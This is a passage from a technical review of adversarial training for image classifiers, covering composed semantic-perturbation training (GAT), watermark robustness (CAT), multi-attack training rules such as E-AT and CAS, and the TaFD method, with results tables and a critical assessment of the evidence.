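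3. Apply the first perturbation and tune its strength separately for each image, with seven steps of Comp-PGD. Each step is about 18% of the interval (3.6 degrees for rotation), so seven steps are enough to cross the interval from any starting point.
4. Apply the second perturbation to the result and tune it in the same way, then the other four.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the finished images with their original labels, and take one gradient step on the weights.

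During training, CAA runs to the end even after the network misclassifies an image, because Hsiung and colleagues want the network to learn from every perturbation. If it stopped at the first mistake, a batch whose order began with noise would contain many images with only noise, since noise alone makes the network of Mądry and colleagues misclassify 39% of the images it otherwise gets right.

Seven steps on each of six perturbations take 42 gradient computations, and the weight update takes one more. Training on noise alone with seven steps would take eight, so GAT needs about five times as much computation per update. On CIFAR-10, 150 passes through the data with GAT-f took 16 hours for a ResNet-50 and 28 for a WideResNet-34, on eight Nvidia V100 processors. GAT-fs took 28 and 55 hours. Optimising the order is slow because the surrogate image needs all six perturbations at each of the six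 positions, or 36 in total. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders to save time, and training still took about three days on 64 processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours.

### Starting from a robust network

GAT further trains a network that already resists L-infinity noise, because Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable. They attribute the instability to the number of different threats the network has to learn at once. Mądry and colleagues had similar trouble with small networks, even when training on noise alone. A network that already withstands noise at least starts with useful predictions on the hardest of the six perturbations.

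Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks had higher clean accuracy than most networks trained from scratch. They report robust accuracy only for the fine-tuned networks, so the published evidence for fine-tuning over training from scratch is limited to clean accuracy.

Norm-trained networks did worse than ordinary networks under semantic attack, so in that respect they are an odd starting point. But further training removes that weakness. On CIFAR-10, the brightness attack succeeded on 11.7% of images for the norm-trained ResNet-50 and on 2.2% for the GAT-fs one.

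Hsiung and colleagues compared the plain cross-entropy loss with the TRADES loss and found that the choice made a large difference. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with the perturbations applied in random order.

| Network | Loss | Semantic attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | cross-entropy | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| | TRADES | 40.4% | 3.7% |
| WideResNet-34 | cross-entropy | 67.8% | 20.1% |
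| | TRADES | 34.0% | 5.0% |

The gap is surprisingly wide, given that TRADES works well for training against noise alone, and the paper doesn't explain it. The penalty weight may have been wrong for composed perturbations, in which case a better setting would close some of the gap. All the GAT results below use the cross-entropy loss.

### Gains and costs

The table compares GAT with ordinary and norm-trained networks. All columns after clean accuracy report robust accuracy, and both composed attacks optimise the order in which they apply the perturbations.

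| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Semantic | Full | AutoAttack (noise only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Mądry | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 49.2% |
| | GAT-f | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% | 38.7% |
| | GAT-fs | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% | 52.5% |
| | GAT-f | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% | 40.0% |
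| | GAT-fs | 83.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Mądry | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 28.9% |
| | GAT-f | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 20.9% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | ordinary | 95.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | TRADES | 90.3% | 34.7% | 10.6% | 44.2% |
| | GAT-fs | 93.6% | 83.7% | 28.2% | 38.2% |

On CIFAR-10, GAT-fs raises the semantic robust accuracy of ResNet-50 to 66.6%, from 21.3% with norm-based training, but lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.3. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, though clean accuracy falls less and accuracy under AutoAttack falls slightly more. On SVHN, GAT has higher clean accuracy than TRADES and loses only some resistance to noise.

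Optimising the order during training hardly affects semantic robustness. GAT-fs is 0.6 points ahead of GAT-f on the ResNet-50 and 1.1 points behind on the WideResNet-34. When the attack includes noise, optimising the order improves robustness by two to three points on CIFAR-10, possibly because noise does the most damage at the end of a sequence. An optimised order would put noise there more often than a random one, so the network would train on stronger noise.

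### When the attacker makes only one or two changes

An ordinary network does at least as well as GAT on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may use only one semantic perturbation. These are the robust accuracies of the ResNet-50s:

| | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| GAT-fs | 80.6% | 80.8% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 79.5% |

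The attacks reduce the GAT network's accuracy very little, but it is already 13 points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. On ImageNet, the two kinds of network are level under the hue attack, and the ordinary one is 11 to 14 points more accurate under the other four. GAT is worth using only if the attacker combines several changes or adds noise.

GAT is usually no better than norm training against noise combined with a single semantic perturbation. Hsiung and colleagues tested such pairs on ImageNet, applying the noise last. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

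| First perturbation | Mądry | GAT-f |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 59.6% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 59.7% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 64.2% |

GAT-f does better only with hue. In the other rows, its weaker resistance to noise cancels or outweighs its gains against the semantic change. When the attacker combines noise with both brightness and contrast, GAT-f is slightly ahead, with 18.4% robust accuracy compared with 16.2%. Its lead is much larger for noise with hue and rotation, at 18.9% compared with 9.2%.

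GAT-f is less sensitive to the order of the perturbations than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Moving the noise from first to last raises the attack's success by 0.1 to 6.7 points against GAT-f and by 3.3 to 9.4 points against the other network.

### Do the perturbations still reinforce each other?

Ordinary and norm-trained networks lost much more accuracy to composed attacks than the single attacks would predict if they acted independently. GAT networks come close to the prediction. For GAT-f on ImageNet, the calculation from the previous section gives

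$$0.600 \times 0.823 \times 0.967 \times 0.932 \times 0.961 \times 0.967 \approx 0.41$$

The measured accuracy is 38.9%. The hue result varies by about three points between runs and the composed result by two, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

| Network | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Sum of single success rates | Composed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, GAT-fs | 71% | 66.6% | 14.9% | 18.8% |
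| ImageNet ResNet-50, GAT-f | 41% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| SVHN WideResNet-34, GAT-fs | 88% | 83.7% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

GAT seems to remove most of the extra damage from combining perturbations. Without that effect, it would not beat ordinary training on semantic attacks, because the single attacks alone would leave the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with about 70% accuracy.

Perturbations still reinforce one another somewhat after adversarial training. As Hsiung and colleagues add perturbations to the attack on ImageNet one at a time, the accuracy of GAT-f falls from 51.0% with hue alone to 48.2% with saturation added, 44.5% with rotation, 42.2% with brightness and 38.9% with contrast. Contrast alone makes the network misclassify 3.3% of the images it otherwise gets right. Added as the fifth perturbation, it makes the network misclassify about 8% of the images it still gets right under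 the first four.

The comparison depends on how well CAA searches, and CAA may search less well against a network trained on its output. If it misses combinations that would fool a GAT network, the measured accuracy is too high and looks closer to the value expected under independence than it should.

Hsiung and colleagues also examined robustness without a gradient search, by sweeping each semantic parameter across its interval on selected images and plotting the loss. The curves for GAT-f were lower, flatter and smoother than those for the ordinary and norm-trained networks. If the loss stays low across the whole interval, no strength of that perturbation does much harm, however an attacker searches for it. But the plots cover only a few chosen images and one perturbation at a time. A sweep over the full test set would properly measure robustness to single attacks, and pairs such as brightness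 and contrast would need only a two-dimensional grid.

### Random changes instead of worst-case ones

GAT spends most of its time searching for damaging strengths. Hsiung and colleagues tested whether random strengths would do nearly as well. They applied semantic perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images in advance, with random strengths and in random order, then ran adversarial training against noise on the altered images. The WideResNet-34s started from random weights, an ordinary network or a TRADES network.

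| Training | Clean | Hue, saturation and noise | Semantic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes, from scratch | 84.9% | 17.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Random changes, from ordinary network | 88.1% | 18.8% | 28.5% | 3.9% |
| Random changes, from TRADES network | 85.4% | 38.3% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| GAT-f | 83.4% | 40.2% | 67.8% | 20.1% |

GAT-f, which optimises the strengths and order of the changes, beats training on random changes by 20 points under the semantic attack and 10 under the full one. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that this optimisation is essential, but random changes account for about two thirds of the improvement over TRADES, which scored 8.1% under the semantic attack. Training on random changes also reduces clean accuracy less.

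The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of the search. Hsiung and colleagues cite the TRADES paper for the training method they used on the random images, whereas GAT-f uses the cross-entropy loss. If the random version did use the TRADES loss, it should be compared with GAT trained with the same loss, which scored 34.0% under the semantic attack and 5.0% under the full one. Training on random changes would then have beaten training on optimised ones by more than 13 points under the semantic attack.

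The random changes were also at a disadvantage because Hsiung and colleagues generated them before training, whereas GAT produces new versions of each image on every pass through the data. A cleaner comparison would draw fresh random strengths for every batch, add PGD noise, and keep the loss and the starting network the same.

### How far the evidence reaches

Hsiung and colleagues test GAT with nearly the same attack they use to train it. The test version takes ten steps per perturbation instead of seven and can try several orders, but it tunes the strengths with the same greedy method. Their joint search over all the strengths fooled the GAT-fs ResNet-50 on only 9.3% of correctly classified images, half as many as CAA did, so surviving that search adds little evidence that the model is robust.

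Sun and colleagues, who are outside the group, provide a more demanding test with longer sequences. These improved on CAA far more against a network trained on composed perturbations than against a norm-trained one, as we would expect if GAT had partly adapted to CAA's way of searching. GAT's published lead over norm training is therefore probably overstated.

The perturbation intervals are also the same in training and testing. GAT networks are trained and tested on rotations of up to 10 degrees, while the comparison networks have had no adversarial training on rotation. The results of Hsiung and colleagues therefore show that a network can learn this set of changes, but not how well it handles a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift or fog. The learning may be narrow, since Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained on rotations with one way of filling the image corners did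 worse with another.

Robust accuracy under the full attack is low even within the training limits. CAA fools the GAT-fs ResNet-50 on 73.5% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, and GAT-f on 80.3% of the ImageNet images it had classified correctly. Noise causes much of the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PGD noise alone lowers the accuracy of GAT-fs from 82.1% to 46.6%, and adding the semantic perturbations lowers it to 21.8%.

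The full attack generates its noise with PGD, which can overstate GAT's robustness. On SVHN, GAT-fs looks slightly more resistant to PGD noise than TRADES, at 54.1% compared with 53.3%. Under AutoAttack the ranking reverses, with 38.2% for GAT-fs and 44.2% for TRADES. At least on SVHN, GAT's 28.2% under the full attack could be well above its true robustness.

Small differences between GAT variants deserve little weight. Hsiung and colleagues kept the checkpoint of each network that scored best on test data during training, which makes the results slightly too favourable. Their reported error margins appear to come from repeating the attack, and results could vary more between training runs. Either problem could explain a half-point gap between GAT-f and GAT-fs, but not a 45-point gap between GAT-fs and norm training.

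### The CARBEN leaderboard

The *CARBEN* website includes a leaderboard for composed attacks, modelled on RobustBench. It lists each network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the semantic attack and the full attack, and ranks networks by the last of these. The top three for each dataset, as Hsiung and colleagues published them in 2022, were:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Semantic | Full |
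|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GAT, WideResNet-34 | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| | Trained with generated images, smaller | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| | Trained with generated images, larger | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |
| ImageNet | GAT, ResNet-50 | 59.96% | 20.94% | 36.21% | 11.65% |
| | Mądry, ResNet-50 | 62.42% | 28.94% | 8.95% | 3.13% |
| | Norm-trained WideResNet-50 | 68.41% | 38.14% | 9.82% | 1.26% |

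The GAT scores differ slightly from those in the later paper, presumably because Hsiung and colleagues retrained the networks or revised the attack in between. GAT leads both lists by a wide margin, but the competing models were trained against noise, and GAT's developers chose the attack. The lists do not show how GAT compares with other defences built for semantic changes.

Ranking by the full attack can also give odd results when scores are close to zero. The third ImageNet network scores higher than the second on clean images, under AutoAttack and under the semantic attack, but ranks below it because it scores two points lower under the full attack.

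In May 2026, Hsiung and colleagues were still inviting submissions through the project's code repository. They ask developers to run the attack in a supplied notebook and submit the results through a form, and they check the results before updating the list. Other researchers can also download the trained GAT networks from the repository and test them with wider intervals or with changes that were absent from training.

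### Composed training for watermarks

A 2026 method applies the same idea to invisible watermarks. In a watermarking system, one network, the embedder, hides a message of, say, 128 bits in an image without visibly changing it, and a second network, the extractor, reads the message back. The watermark has to survive later changes to the image such as cropping, recolouring and compression, often one after another. Developers usually train for this by applying random changes to the watermarked image before the extractor reads it.

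Satheesh, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Adversarial Training for Robust Visual Watermarking*, replace the random choice with a learned attacker. They call the method CAT. Their attacker composes two changes from a library of three families:

- value changes, such as brightness, contrast and hue
- compression and blur
- geometric changes, such as rotation, cropping and perspective

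They stop at two because longer sequences either ruined the images or forced them to weaken each change a lot.

The attacker is a small neural network. It processes the watermarked image with a pretrained vision network and scores every change in the library. It adds random noise to the scores and applies the change with the highest total. It then chooses a second change based on the altered image and the first choice.

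A choice like this has no gradient, so CAT uses the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. It applies only the chosen change to the image, but computes gradients as if it had applied a weighted mixture of all the changes. The gradient then shows which other choices would have done more damage. CAA's scheduler also uses a mixture to get a gradient, but it computes the loss on the blended image, whereas CAT computes the loss on an image that an attacker could produce.

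GAT-f applies the changes in a random order and searches for the worst-case strengths, whereas CAT learns which changes to use and in what order but draws their strengths at random from fixed ranges. Satheesh and colleagues describe the attacker as optimising the strengths too, but their procedure doesn't optimise them.

CAT is fast because a single backward pass updates the watermarking networks to reduce reading errors and the attacker to increase them, without a new search for every batch. This adds only 20–30% to training time. An earlier min-max method for watermarks, Wen and Aydore's *ROMark* (2019), had to run the extractor repeatedly to find damaging changes.

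A learned attacker can easily end up using one destructive sequence on every image. To prevent this, CAT rewards the attacker for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. It also trains the watermark for five passes through the data before turning on the attacker. Without the entropy reward, the extractor read only 50.3% of the bits correctly in two-step training, no better than guessing, compared with 96.5% for the full method. Hsiung and colleagues met similar instability when they trained from scratch, but they solved it by starting from a robust network.

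Satheesh and colleagues compared CAT with random training on three watermarking systems, using the same budget of changes for both. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduced one of these systems. The table gives results on 1,000 photographs, averaged over pairs of changes.

| System and message length | Bits correct, random | Bits correct, CAT | Capacity, random | Capacity, CAT |
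|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSeal 0.0, 96 bits | 96.1% | 97.8% | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0, 256 bits | 82.9% | 82.7% | 96.1 | 108.3 |
| PixelSeal, 128 bits | 95.2% | 96.5% | 98.8 | 107.7 |

Capacity estimates how many bits of information get through reliably. For a message of n bits, each read correctly with probability p, it is

$$n\,\big(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big)$$

CAT raised capacity by 9% to 13% in this test. With single changes instead of pairs, it raised PixelSeal's capacity by 63.5%, as the share of correct bits rose from 84.9% to 92.5%.

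Capacity is a poor guide to worst-case robustness because it can rise when a watermark gets better against one attack and worse against another. Suppose a system reads 80% of bits correctly under each of two attacks, which gives a capacity of 0.28 per bit. If those figures change to 95% and 65%, the average stays at 80% but capacity rises to 0.39. Something similar happened to VideoSeal 1.0, whose capacity rose by 12.7% while its overall share of correct bits fell slightly. That share rose from 89.7% to 93.8% against pairs of compression changes but fell from 87.5% to 84.0% against pairs of value changes.

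The gains are also small where PixelSeal is weakest. Against two geometric changes in a row, the share of correct bits rose from 92.2% to 92.8%, less than for any other kind of pair. On an unfamiliar video dataset, CAT raised VideoSeal 1.0's capacity against two compression changes from 33.3 to 69.4, but the model's overall capacity fell from 104.3 to 99.1. Satheesh and colleagues warn that this can happen if the attacker's choices become too narrow.

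We can't compare these numbers directly with robust accuracy, because Satheesh and colleagues average over a fixed set of pairs instead of searching for the worst sequence for each image. Their test has one advantage over the main GAT results. The comparison network trained on the same kinds of change, so the test measures what the learned attacker adds to random training, which in most cases is a modest improvement.

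*Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) reports that training a watermarking model against several difficult kinds of attack at once lowers clean accuracy and limits robustness. Its alternative, AdvMark, has two stages. The first trains mainly the embedder against adversarial attacks. The second adjusts each watermarked image directly, so that the message survives distortions and attempts to redraw the image with a generative model.

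## Training on several perturbation types without composing them

GAT trains a network on images changed in several ways in a row. A simpler approach makes only one change to each image, rotating one, adding noise to another and shifting the hue of a third. This prepares the network for an attacker who picks a single perturbation type for each image, a setting called the union of the perturbation types.

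A composed attacker can do everything a union attacker can, as long as every perturbation interval includes a setting that leaves the image unchanged. In that case, robustness to composed perturbations implies robustness to their union.

A classifier can be robust to each perturbation type alone and still fail when they are combined. Suppose a uniform grey picture has a pixel value of 0.5, and a classifier labels it "day" if the value is above 0.25 and "night" if it is below. Within the intervals of Hsiung and colleagues, brightness alone can lower the value to 0.30 and contrast alone can lower it to 0.35, so the label stays "day". Multiplying by 0.7 (contrast) and then subtracting 0.2 (brightness) lowers the value to 0.15, which changes the label to "night".

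If the attacker can make only one change per image, training on the union directly is an easier problem and may give better results than GAT.

### Four training rules

Suppose there are K attacks, and x_k is the altered image that attack k finds for x. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two rules in 2019, which minimise either the average loss over the attacks or the largest loss:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(F(x_k),y) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max_{k}\, L(F(x_k),y)$$

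The maximum rule is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with the union as the set of allowed changes. Both rules require running every attack on every image before each weight update, so the compute they need grows in proportion to K.

Madaan and colleagues cut the cost by drawing one attack at random for each batch. Croce and Hein refined the draw in 2022 with a fine-tuning method called E-AT, which picks an attack more often if the network does badly against it. With e_k for a running average of the loss under attack k, the probability of picking it is

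$$p_k = \frac{e_k}{\sum_{j} e_j}$$

Croce and Hein designed E-AT for L-infinity and L1 noise. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues extended it to other kinds of attack in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025).

For example, suppose that a network's loss is 1.5 under noise, 0.6 under a colour change and 0.9 under a distortion that bends the picture. The average rule minimises the mean loss, which is 1.0. The maximum rule trains only on the noisy image. Uniform sampling picks each attack a third of the time, whereas E-AT picks noise 50% of the time, the colour change 20% and the distortion 30%.

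Uniform sampling and the average rule push the weights in the same direction on average, but sampling varies more from step to step. Sampling should therefore give similar results with a fraction of the computation, and Dai and colleagues found that it does. They trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch against L2 noise, L-infinity noise, the flow fields of StAdv (Xiao and colleagues) and the colour functions of ReColorAdv. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

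| Rule | Clean | Average of four attacks | Union | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 hours |
| Average | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 hours |
| Uniform sampling | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 hours |

The average accuracies are nearly identical, but the maximum rule's union accuracy is about seven points higher. An average doesn't show whether the attacks fool the same images. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, union accuracy is 60% when they fool exactly the same images and 20% when they fool entirely different ones.

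### Choosing the next attack as a bandit problem

Uniform sampling does not account for how training on one attack can help or harm robustness to another, as the trade-off matrix of Wang and colleagues showed. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), still uses one attack per update but learns which choices help most. It treats the choice among 21 attacks as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler at a row of slot machines, who sees a payout only from the machine just played and must divide the plays between the best machine so far and those hardly tried.

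The reward for choosing attack v has two parts. The first measures how fast the network is learning to resist v itself. CAS fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss over the most recent updates that used v, then multiplies the negative of the slope by a weight w_v that reflects the attack's importance. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 counts as much as a fall from 0.20 to 0.18, so attacks with large losses don't dominate.

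The other part measures what training on v does for the other attacks:

$$R_v^{\text{trade-off}} = \sum_{k\neq v} w_k\,\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\text{prev}}}{L_k^{\text{curr}}}$$

The two losses L_k come from the two most recent updates that used attack k, and n_{v,k} counts how often CAS chose v between them. Suppose the loss under L-infinity noise falls from 2.0 to 1.8, and three of the ten updates in between used blur. Blur's share of the improvement is then 0.3 × log(2.0/1.8) = 0.032. Multiplying this by the noise attack's weight of 6 gives a reward of 0.19. If the loss had risen, blur would have received a penalty.

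This is a rough way to assign credit. If fog also accounted for three of the ten updates, it would get the same reward as blur even if blur had produced all the improvement. The differences should partly emerge over many intervals, but an attack that CAS picks often will always be credited with a large share of any general improvement.

CAS then adds the two parts into a total reward R_v and converts it into a score s_v and a probability π_v:

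$$s_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}, \qquad \pi_v = \frac{w_v s_v}{\sum_j w_j s_j}$$

N_v is the number of times CAS has chosen v, N is the total number of choices, and α is 10 in the main experiments. A reward of 0.19 contributes 6.7 to the score, compared with 1 for a reward of zero. The square root term adds more to the score of attacks that CAS has chosen less often. After 2,100 updates, it adds 0.39 for an attack chosen 100 times and 1.24 for one chosen ten times.

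Wang and colleagues took a small ResNet that already resisted L-infinity noise and fine-tuned it for ten passes through CIFAR-10. They gave each of the three norm attacks a weight of 6 and each of the 18 other attacks, labeled semantic in the table, a weight of 1, so the norm attacks make up half of the weighted average.

| Training | Clean | Norm attacks | Semantic attacks | Weighted average | Seconds |
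|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% | 33.5% | – |
| Fixed order | 82.9% | 54.0% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 2,375 |
| Uniform sampling | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 51.4% | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 83.6% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 2,391 |
| Average of all attacks | 84.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.4% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 47,824 |
| CAS | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 51.8% | 2,408 |

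The accuracies are for CIFAR-10, but the times are averages over three datasets. PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack and uses projection to remove the parts that conflict.

CAS is about twenty times faster than averaging all the attacks, but so are the other methods that use one attack per update. On CIFAR-10, CAS beats uniform sampling by 0.4 points, which is about how much each method's results vary between runs. The bandit therefore adds little to a random choice there, although CAS has the highest clean accuracy. Its advantage is clearer on SVHN, where it scored 57.8%, compared with 56.3% for E-AT and 55.9% for uniform sampling. Removing the trade-off reward on SVHN lowered its score by 2.0 points, so the credit scheme seems to work despite being rough.

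The attack weights also affect the results. When every attack had a weight of 1, CAS reached 50.4% on norm attacks and 53.0% on semantic ones. Giving each norm attack a weight of 12 raised the first figure to 53.2% and lowered the second to 49.2%.

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for switching attacks frequently. Suppose a network has trained on one attack and now trains on another, which moves its weights by Δθ. The change in the average loss over the two attacks is at most roughly

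$$-\|g\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Here g is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between g and the gradient for the new attack alone, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. If ψ is below 90 degrees, a short move is safe because the first term outweighs the second. But the second term grows with the square of the distance, so training for long on the new attack can undo what the network learned from the old one. The fixed-order results fit this account, since cycling through the attacks came within 0.6 points of CAS.

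### Adding attacks over time

The rules so far assume that the developer knows every attack before training starts. Dai and colleagues consider a network that is already in use when somebody publishes a new attack. Retraining from scratch is slow, so they fine-tune the network for ten passes through the data. They call the whole process continual robust training.

Fine-tuning a network only on a new attack makes it less robust to the attacks it was previously trained against. For example, after a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 noise was fine-tuned on StAdv alone, its accuracy under L2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

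To reduce forgetting, they penalise the attack for moving the network's raw class scores, before the conversion to probabilities. With z(x) for the list of scores and C(x) for the images that the attack can make from x, the penalty for one image is

$$R(x) = \max_{x'\in C(x)} \lVert z(x') - z(x)\rVert_2$$

Training minimises the adversarial loss plus the average penalty multiplied by a weight λ. TRADES has a similar penalty but compares probabilities instead of scores. Dai and colleagues save time by searching for the worst x' with a single gradient step.

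They motivate the penalty with a theorem. The difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the scores on average, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. If neither attack can move the scores far, both losses must stay close to the clean loss and therefore to each other. But the bound includes the score change under the unseen attack, which training on the known attack doesn't directly limit. So the theorem makes it plausible, but doesn't guarantee, that robustness will transfer to new attacks.

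In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the network trains first against L2 noise and then against StAdv, L-infinity noise and ReColorAdv, in that order. The first two rows of the table show results for networks trained only against L2 noise, and the other rows for networks trained on the whole sequence.

| Training | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | ReColorAdv | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
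| L2 only | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 1.2% |
| L2 only, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 54.4% | 31.3% |
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 42.3% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 46.0% | 19.2% |
| E-AT sampling | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| E-AT sampling, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 58.9% | 34.9% |
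| Maximum rule | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 57.7% | 36.0% |

Most of the penalty's benefit appears before the network trains on the new attacks. A network trained with the penalty against L2 noise alone has a union accuracy of 31.3%, higher than that of the E-AT network trained on all four attacks without it. Further fine-tuning adds less than four percentage points.

Some of that early gain may come from weaker attacks rather than a more robust network, because a penalty on score differences can flatten the gradients that an attack follows. Dai and colleagues tested StAdv and ReColorAdv with 20 gradient steps and no gradient-free search. They used the full AutoAttack for the two kinds of noise, where the penalty's first-stage gains are much smaller.

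E-AT with the penalty took 26.9 hours over the whole sequence, less than half as long as training from scratch with the maximum rule. But fine-tuning with the maximum rule and no penalty took about as long, at 26.8 hours, and had slightly higher union accuracy. The penalised network has better clean and average accuracy, and each later update is quicker, at 3.4 hours for the last attack compared with 8.5. Dai and colleagues report that training from scratch beats fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

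They also tried a penalty that takes less compute because it uses random noise instead of searching for the worst change. It improved robustness to unseen attacks when used in the first stage of training, but often reduced union accuracy when used in fine-tuning.

### Separate weights for different kinds of attack

These methods all train one set of weights on every attack. Xie, He and Fang (2026) argue in *TaFD* that noise and colour changes place conflicting demands on those weights.

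Their argument concerns g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The longer g is, the more a small amount of noise can raise the loss. A small colour change can raise the loss only if g has a component along the directions in which colours change. But a classifier unaffected by both noise and colour changes would be useless, because it also has to respond to differences between classes. Xie and colleagues express this by requiring the inner product of g with some direction u to be at least C.

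We can illustrate the conflict with an image of two numbers, where horizontal movement is a colour change and vertical movement is everything else. Let u be (3, 4) and C be 20. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement is (2.4, 3.2), with a length of 4. A classifier that ignores colour needs a vertical gradient, and the shortest one is (0, 5), with a length of 5. Ignoring colour therefore makes small noise 25% more damaging. In general, with V for the set of colour directions,

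$$\min \|g\| = \frac{C}{\|u\|}, \qquad \min_{g \perp V} \|g\| \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u, V)}$$

If colour helps to tell the classes apart, a classifier that stops using it must react more strongly to the rest of the image. This argument covers only small changes and doesn't establish how large the conflict is for real images.

TaFD, short for threat-aware frequency decoupling, responds by giving different kinds of attack their own weights.

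1. For each known attack, it measures how the energy of the attacked images divides among low, middle and high frequencies, separately for brightness and colour.
2. It groups attacks with similar profiles into six clusters.
3. It trains a small classifier, the router, to predict from an image alone which cluster the attack belongs to.
4. At several layers of the main network, it filters the features with a frequency mask learned for that cluster and passes them to weights reserved for it. An ordinary convolution processes the unfiltered features alongside, and the layer adds the two results.

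Xie and colleagues tested two kinds of noise and five colour attacks, one at a time. The table gives average robust accuracy. MobileViT-XS is a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | TaFD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 60.2% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileViT-XS | 53.3% | 42.0% |
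| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 31.9% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileViT-XS | 26.6% | 17.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileViT-XS | 17.1% | 11.5% |

The paper's headline gain of about 11 points is for MobileViT-XS on CIFAR-10, and the mean gain over the six settings is about 6 points. TaFD also led in all six settings, by 4.3 to 10.7 points, when the test set included StAdv and an attack that moves along a learned model of natural images.

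Accuracy varies widely across the attacks in these averages. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, TaFD kept only 13.6% accuracy under L-infinity noise. RAMP, a 2024 method designed for several norms, kept 25.5% under the same noise but only 2.9% under a colour-filter attack called ACE. Xie and colleagues don't report union accuracy, but it can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, so it is at most 13.6% for TaFD, 7.3% for training on the average of all attacks and 1.8% for RAMP. TaFD's advantage in this setting is therefore probably not just an effect of averaging.

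The separate weights seem to matter more than the frequency masks. Without any separation, the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34 averaged 26.0%. Separate weights without frequency masks raised this to 29.4%, and adding the masks raised it to 31.9%.

The results are less secure for two reasons. First, some of the competing networks did suspiciously badly, which may be due to poor tuning. RAMP kept 35.8% accuracy under L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT-XS but only 3.3% with ResNet-34. Second, TaFD's router makes a hard choice that has no gradient, so a gradient-based attack has to substitute a smooth approximation. Xie and colleagues did this and also tried an attack designed to fool the router and the main network together. It often fooled the router but did no more damage than the standard attack. A stronger test would steer the image towards each of the six clusters in turn and keep the most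 damaging result, or add a search that needs no gradients.

### The worst of 180 attacks

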